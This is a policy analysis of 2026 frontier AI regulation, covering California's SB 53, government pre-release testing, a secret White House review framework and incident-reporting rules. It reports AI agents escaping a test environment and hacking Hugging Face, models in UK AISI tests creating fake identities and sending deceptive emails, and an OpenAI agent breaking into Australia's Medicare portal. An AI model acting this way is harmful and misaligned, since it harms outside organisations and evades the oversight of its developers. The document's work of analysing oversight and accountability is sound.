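### What the first year of SB 53 produced

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest account of SB 53's first year and examines how California should put the law into practice. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies check what they say. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned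 after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The economic model relies on an assumption that does not hold when developers publish whatever they like, and verification would make it hold. But SB 53 does much more about trust than about verification. It protects employees who report dangers or violations, and it lets the attorney general sue over false statements. It gives no official new power to inspect a company or demand the evidence behind a report. According to CSIS, the legislature added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

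The Carnegie report concedes some of this, calling the law a "critical first step" and recommending that California build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report is well informed but not entirely detached. One author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the earlier California report, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the companies' confidential summaries.

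Official evidence is scarce so far. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on the incidents it reviews, but they will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Any judgment of the first year has to rest mainly on three disputes about OpenAI.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group said it hadn't done so. The accusation isn't proof of a breach, but this is roughly how the law should work, since an outside group could compare OpenAI's commitment with what it had published. The matter would have ended with a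 complaint if the commitment had been a voluntary pledge, but SB 53 allows the attorney general, and only the attorney general, to take the company to court for failing to follow its framework.

The second dispute concerned the attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the categories in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and a serious hack can involve none of these. This is a significant gap in a law intended to produce evidence before a disaster. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

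The attorney general then sued OpenAI on 15 November, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The court has not yet tested these claims. The complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, but not SB 53.

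If the allegations are right, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its assurances were wrong until the agents attacked another company. SB 53 did require confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but a company can only report the risks it has noticed.

### Objections and replies

Developers worry that disclosure will help their competitors. A detailed account of how a company tests a model, or which safeguards it uses, may show rivals how to build a model. All three state laws therefore allow redactions to protect trade secrets. In the economic model, redaction reduces what a company loses by disclosing, but it also reduces how much the company discloses. The company decides what to remove. It must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to show that text to anyone. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns companies against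 redacting so much that the disclosures lose their value. A company risks little by ignoring this advice if no official compares the two versions.

The argument for secrecy is stronger where publication would endanger the public. A report that explained exactly how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers, and a plan of the defences around a model's weights would help thieves. These concerns justify carefully redacting such details, but not withholding the whole report. A developer can, for example, report that a safeguard failed in 2% of attempts without publishing the attempts.

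In the United States, companies can also object that disclosure laws compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't too burdensome. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and other disputed categories of content. A court might distinguish between a model's release date and test results, which look like facts, and a company's judgement about how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, which is closer to an opinion.

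SB 53 reduces this legal risk by letting companies set their own thresholds and describe their own approach, but this also makes the disclosures less informative. A law that told developers which risks to discuss and what conclusions to address would be more useful to readers but easier to challenge.

Another objection is that companies will write documents just to meet the formal requirements. A developer with a weak safety plan can comply by describing it honestly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". Requiring companies to follow their published frameworks may even make things worse, because cautious lawyers will advise them to promise less. More companies could then word their frameworks as loosely as xAI's.

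The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep thresholds and test methods out of statute, but a less convincing argument against any minimum standard, since a regulator can update standards more quickly than a legislature can. New York's approach may be more promising. Its law requires detail and lets officials write rules, so the new office could reject a framework that only restates the headings. It is unclear whether the office will have the staff or confidence to do so.

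Disclosure laws should cost small companies fairly little. A developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to publish a framework or summaries of its risk assessments. For each new model, SB 53 requires it to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must still report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the protections for whistleblowers, but these duties cost little unless something goes wrong. Such a developer is also unlikely to be small in the ordinary sense, since SB 1047 paired the same computing threshold with a training cost of at least $100 million. New York charges only large developers for the cost of its new office. Because the three states' requirements are similar, a company can probably use much the same framework in all of them.

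The thresholds may exempt too many companies. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that it may need to return to the issue. The EU's AI Office can already apply the rules to a smaller model by designating it, which seems better than lowering the threshold for everyone.

### Between full publication and secrecy

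Most of these objections are to publication, but a company can disclose information without publishing it. The public might learn how often a safeguard failed and what the company did about it, while an auditor could read the complete test records and a small group of officials could see the details that matter for national security.

Existing laws already tailor some disclosures to the recipient. Under California's law, information about internal use goes to officials because the public can't directly observe a model that a company hasn't released. The EU's documentation rules give one set of information to the AI Office and another to companies that build on a model. Illinois is to give outside auditors the most access. Under the text its senate passed, an auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but the developer may protect secrets by requiring the auditor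 to work on its premises and restricting note-taking.

Under the Illinois text, the developer need only give the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the auditor, a private firm hired by the developer, could know more than the attorney general, who enforces the law. The text exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom of information rules, which removes much of the reason for withholding it, though legislators might still fear that a state agency would leak secrets.

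A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would also give licensed private verifiers access to unredacted material. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the verifiers would have to describe what they reviewed, how they reviewed it, and any limits on their assessment. These descriptions would be valuable even to people who never see the underlying records, because a finding of "no serious problems" means much less if the company refused to show the verifier its internal test logs.

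Aggregated reports are another compromise, but they are poorly suited to frontier AI. A hospital regulator can publish anonymous figures on thousands of hospitals without identifying any of them. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so a figure detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes.

Delayed disclosure might work better, because a description of a flaw is most dangerous before the company fixes it, and a trade secret loses value as newer models replace the old one. SB 53 already requires companies to keep unredacted documents for five years. A legislature could also require them to publish the redacted passages after a year or two, unless an official agreed that they were still sensitive. Companies would have to justify continued secrecy to that official, and would know that readers could eventually check whether a redaction hid sensitive information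 or something embarrassing.

A weakness of restricted access is that the public has to trust the people who have it. An auditor who finds a problem must be free to report it, and an official who receives the report must be able to act. In the earlier example, a developer withheld a test result about cyberattacks. Leaving it out of the published summary might well be misleading under SB 53, but somebody would still have to discover the omission. An auditor with the full test records would be much more likely to do so. The public would need to know only the failure rate and what the company did before releasing the model, not the attack plans.

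## Government testing before release

Government testers can run a developer's model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of what it can do. They may find dangerous behaviour that the company missed or left out of its report, and there is still time to fix it before release. How accountable this makes the company depends on who learns the results and who can act on them.

### How a test works

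CAISI announced its latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. NIST says they allow for testing before and after release, and for joint research.

Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, so they often weaken or remove these safeguards for government tests. If a model refuses to write malicious software, the tester cannot tell whether it could have written it. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure that ability directly. A separate test of the finished version can then show how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. Both results matter, because safeguards can fail and someone who steals the model can remove them.

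CAISI focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a typical cyber test, evaluators put a model into a simulated computer network with planted weaknesses and see how far it gets without help. For biology, they might ask questions that only an experienced specialist could answer, or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only the internet. Governments have an advantage in this testing because their experts know from classified work which steps in building a weapon are hard. Experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI runs.

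The tests also carry risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safety filters, and its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned to real targets. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. Government testers therefore need to be accountable to someone too. In this case, the public found out because UK AISI disclosed the incident.

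### Who sees the results

By May, CAISI had carried out at least 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But in June 2026 the White House, citing national security, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). The tests continue, and the results now circulate inside the government.

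UK AISI still publishes some findings, but because it relies on companies' goodwill, it has a reason to be careful about publishing anything that might lose it access to the next model.

NIST announced the May agreements in a short press release, which leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge them:

- how long before release CAISI receives a model
- whether it can see the company's own test results
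- whether the company can object to publication
- what the company must do if CAISI finds a serious danger.

The release attributes the renegotiation of the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. It doesn't identify the terms that changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new agreements are stricter or looser.

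In the earlier example of the withheld result, CAISI's testers might well have found that the model helped with cyberattacks. But nothing in the public description of the agreements would have required the company to delay the release or allowed the testers to warn anyone outside the government.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route for testing, alongside CAISI's agreements. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a process with four steps:

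1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
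4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which normally comes before public release, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

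The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking might never become a covered model, even if it could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

The order also moved influence away from CAISI. In May, NIST described the center as the industry's main government contact for testing. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the new process and told them to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone else, but it is used to working in secret.

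The order doesn't specify what happens if officials find a serious problem on the thirtieth day. A company can't use the order to challenge the NSA's decision, because a standard final clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Under the final text, nothing in the relevant section may "be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Policy Press reads this as explicitly forbidding the FDA approach, but it only stops officials from citing this section as their authority for a licensing scheme. Another clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

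### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework for carrying out the order by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with staff from those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish the framework.

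Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Several officials share the review, rather than a single office. They keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them.

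Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. They learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the company then has less time to fix anything serious, and its staff may have been using the model for months. Nolan noticed another reported provision, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. If this means the company's employees, it would be one of the few rules anywhere that restrict a developer's internal use of an unreleased model. It might instead mean government employees, and nobody can tell without the text.

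The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exempts the leading Chinese models, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes as part of a surge of interest in cheaper AI. A voluntary process was never likely to reach Chinese companies, but the exemption also means that an American developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights. The developer couldn't reverse that step if someone later found a danger. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that by 5 August the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

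Smaller developers and open-source companies were mostly absent from the briefings. Some told Fortune they feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

### Requests to publish it

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the framework. Gold (2026) first reported the request in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. It also argues that more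 public debate would serve the administration's own aim of keeping the United States ahead of China. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) stresses that secrecy gives the largest developers a commercial advantage, because they know the rules and their smaller competitors don't.

Officials said they refused mainly because of national security and because the document was still evolving. TechRadar reported that a White House official also told reporters the government didn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

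Security is a good reason to keep some of the material secret. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold, and the test questions might help attackers. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that generally favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that this is no reason to hide how the programme works. An attacker would gain little from learning who makes a decision, how long it takes or how a company can object. The argument that the document is still changing is weaker, since agencies can publish a rule and revise it later.

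A Semafor columnist offered a different defence, arguing that the public shouldn't fear that the government is hiding its method, because it doesn't have much of one yet. The framework is seven pages long, which gives this argument some support.

That figure comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. Protect Democracy argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose value within weeks because new models were already passing through the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

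In its reply of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the accompanying index, which describes each document without revealing its contents. The government withheld the framework, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It pointed to a draft of the executive order from May for the framework's legal authority, but withheld that draft too.

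Courts usually defer to the government on national security, so that claim may succeed. The claim about deliberation looks weaker because this exemption generally protects advice and drafts that come before a decision, not the policy an agency adopts. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds.

### Is it still voluntary?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to the removal of both from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

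Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Two people told CNBC that by mid-July, officials were deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the companies had previously chosen these early users themselves, through the Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. The White House said participation was voluntary, and the June order disclaims any authority to require approval for a release.

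The index from the lawsuit is better evidence than the anonymous accounts. It lists 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government says it derived the names from customer lists the companies submitted. The earliest record is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were clearing companies' customers more than five weeks before the White House finished the framework for doing so.

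Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner works. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the government set the standard, choose the early users and influence the release date. After what happened to Anthropic, every developer knows the risk of refusing. Conner's examples of abuse are hypothetical but easy to imagine. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale.

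Like the president's opponents, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a "de facto licensing regime". He thinks it may prove more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration did. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass the ordinary rulemaking process.

The consequences for a company that declines government testing depend on the type of review. If the review is voluntary, the company loses only what the programme offers, such as feedback from government experts, and can still release its model on the day it chose. Under a licensing system, it can't release the model at all. In an intermediate case, it may lawfully release the model but has to expect officials to respond in some other way, such as by imposing an export control or ending a contract.

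CAISI's testing agreements appear to be voluntary by this standard. The August framework is harder to classify, partly because there is no well-documented case of a developer refusing a review and releasing a covered model anyway. The export controls are weaker evidence than they appear, since Conner doesn't show that Anthropic had refused a review. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI may have agreed to the delay because it shared the government's concerns.

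According to an analysis of the order on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' advice, participation may still be close to mandatory in practice because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Fenwick reminds companies that the government is also a major customer. A cautious board that reads such advice will probably agree to the review.

The testing is therefore voluntary in law, but "voluntary" is a misleading description of how the most capable closed models reached the public in the summer of 2026. Calling the system a licence is also too generous, because a proper licence has published criteria, an official who makes the decision and usually a right of appeal. An open licensing system would be more accountable than the current arrangement, under which a company can't easily challenge a delay it has formally agreed to, and the administration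 can tell critics that it never made a decision.

### Compulsory testing without a veto

Congress could replace this arrangement with testing that developers must accept. The main choice is whether the tester could then stop a release.

| | Testing by consent | Compulsory testing without a veto | Release approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CAISI's and UK AISI's agreements | OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 | China's registration rules |
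| The company refuses a test | It can still release the model | It breaks the law | It cannot release the model |
| Officials find a serious danger | The company decides what to do | The company decides, but must publish the findings and its response | Officials can refuse the release |
| Officials run out of time | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | The release waits |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and give it more money and staff. Once CAISI was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate the models' abilities and safeguards before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish what CAISI found and how it had responded to those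 findings.

This last duty is the most valuable part of the proposal. Today a company can ignore a bad test result, and the public may never know. Under OpenAI's plan, a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to defend that decision publicly, and anyone harmed by the model could use the published finding in court.

OpenAI has an interest in a tester that can't block its releases. Its plan would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish testing within a period set by law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the plan's title, points out that the requirement would then bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test their models.

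Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days to test each model, and CAISI had enough staff for only two full evaluations at a time. If four developers submitted models in the same week, two could go on sale untested without anyone breaking the law. Developers wouldn't need to plan this, since they often release models within days of each other. A future Congress could also make the testing duty meaningless without repealing it, by cutting CAISI's already small budget.

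OpenAI answers that the duty should start only when CAISI has the expertise and capacity to carry it out. But the plan gives no date, so an underfunded center might never reach that point. OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress displaced the state laws first, companies could be free of them for years before the federal rules worked.

There is a good argument for some deadline. Without one, a slow or hostile agency could block a model by never finishing its report, which would give the agency a veto Congress had not approved. A better rule might allow CAISI one short extension if it explained the delay to Congress. Developers that wanted faster releases would then have a reason to lobby for a larger testing budget.

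A larger budget wouldn't solve every problem with testing. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure two of the risks that OpenAI emphasises, loss of control and AI systems that speed up their own development. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it tests. It needs their help, but a company that helps design a test can also steer it towards things its models do well. Khan suggests that because there are about five frontier developers, the government might test their models faster and more independently than the private evaluators OpenAI also wants to involve.

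### Approval before release

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models using a power unrelated to the proposal. Several members of Congress have since introduced bills that would let officials stop a model in some circumstances.

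Requiring government approval before release gives a bad test result an immediate consequence. It also makes officials share responsibility for the models they approve, which could make them careful, or much too slow if they fear blame more than delay.

Supporters often compare government testing before release to the approval of medicines. Just Security calls the comparison imperfect because a drug is a fixed compound with a known formula, while a model may behave differently after further training, with a clever user or when connected to other software. Approval of the tested version may therefore mean little for the system people use six months later. An approval law would need a rule about which changes require a new test, and developers now update their models so often that this rule could matter more than the first approval.

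In China, approval works through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public in mainland China a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Registration is formally a filing, but in practice officials review the application and the company waits for them to accept it before launching. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

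A technical document from February 2024, which the authorities later developed into a national standard, lists 31 risks that companies have to test for, including discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and content that violates "core socialist values". A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

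These rules haven't prevented Chinese companies from building some of the world's best open models, so requiring approval need not cripple an industry. But they provide little evidence of how well approval would control catastrophic risks. Most of the tests check what a model says, which is much easier than finding out whether it could carry out a cyberattack. The measures do regulate training data, but they exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. Some of the most serious recent incidents began with such internal use. The measures also serve as a tool of censorship, and a company denied approval has little chance of overturning the decision in an independent court.

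Even so, a Chinese developer can read the standard it has to meet, and the regulator publishes the names of the services it has registered. Americans can't read the August framework or find out which models have gone through it.

An American approval law would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include the protections that speech receives. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To block a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. A similar rule for AI would require the government to justify each delay to a judge, instead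 of leaving a company to wait for approval.

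## Duties to report, answer and give access

Even a strict approval system would miss some failures, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it or long after officials approve it. Governments then mostly depend on the developer to tell them what happened. A duty to cooperate begins with such an event or with an official's request, whereas a duty to publish documents follows a schedule. A developer can spend months on a safety framework and have lawyers check every sentence, but it has to report an accident while its staff still know little about it, and officials may then ask questions it would rather not answer.

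### What a developer might have to do

A full duty to cooperate would have six parts:

1. Notify the authorities and anyone affected soon after an incident.
2. Preserve the evidence, such as logs of what an agent did and the version of the model behind it.
3. Answer officials' questions truthfully and completely.
4. Admit investigators and let them examine the model.
5. Correct the fault and show that the correction works.
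6. Help those harmed, for example by telling them how the agent got in and what it took.

California's SB 53 covers little beyond the duty to report. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, the report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that officials would still need to ask how hard it was for the model to escape its test environment, what instructions it had, how the company noticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

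For most of the other parts, American officials rely on the company's goodwill. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that voluntary investigations of this kind have produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. It recommends that legislators require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and specify which data developers must keep. Google was less forthcoming than OpenAI. After its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, Google took nearly two months to tell the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

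### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it hacked the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords.

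OpenAI's security staff had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

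OpenAI told Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened, but apparently didn't learn of it until about day 54. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 29 days or so.

### Would the definitions cover it?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the definitions on Counsel Stack:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
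- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Medicare agent injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth part of the definition could apply. That seems unlikely, because the agent broke into somebody else's server and nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face attack met the definition, mainly because it would be hard to show that the attack increased catastrophic risk. They add that officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until they have the information that a report is supposed to give them.

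New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, but New York nearly had a broader one. The original RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, covered any case in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach would have met the first condition and arguably the second. The legislature replaced this wording in the amendment the governor signed in March 2026.

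In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying internal files from a statistics website doesn't clearly fit any of these. Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. It's also unclear whether the EU would expect a report about a breach in Australia.

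Several proposals in the US Congress would cover more. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from 2026, doesn't require actual harm, according to FPF, although it drops the category for deceptive models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on another bill, the FRONTIER Act, counts four triggers for a report, three of which, including loss of control, require no harm. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of the Medicare agent, because it could have stopped the agent at any time if it had noticed what it was doing. A good definition of loss of control would have to address this argument.

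The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would cover the breach most clearly. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The bill exempts some behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, but the Medicare agent was working on an ordinary research task. The Commerce Department would first have to designate the model as one the law covers.

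Moran's bill also covers near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or somebody outside the company prevented it. If an agent reached the controls of a power station but could do nothing because an engineer had disconnected them for repairs that morning, the company would have to report it even though nobody lost power. Near misses are useful because they are common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

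A broad definition could give officials more reports than they can read. Models often try to get around restrictions during development, and Moran's bill could require a report on many of these attempts. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a narrower approach. A developer would write a "national security case" for each frontier model before releasing it, and would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in it. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not enter other organisations' systems unnoticed, it would have had to report the Medicare breach. But this approach rewards vague claims, as does SB 53's requirement that companies follow frameworks they write themselves.

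### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ in length and in what starts them. The last column of the table shows when OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach if each rule had been in force and covered it. The dates are calculated from 12 August, the latest OpenAI could have learned of the breach.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Medicare report due |
|---|---|---|---|
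| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 27 August |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 27 August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | The developer knows of the incident or reasonably believes it happened | 19 August |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer learns that its model was involved | 17 August |
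| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 15 August |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed every one of these dates.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 and the Great American AI Act draft shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights or property. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Fischer and Presta say the Illinois duty begins at the start of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028.

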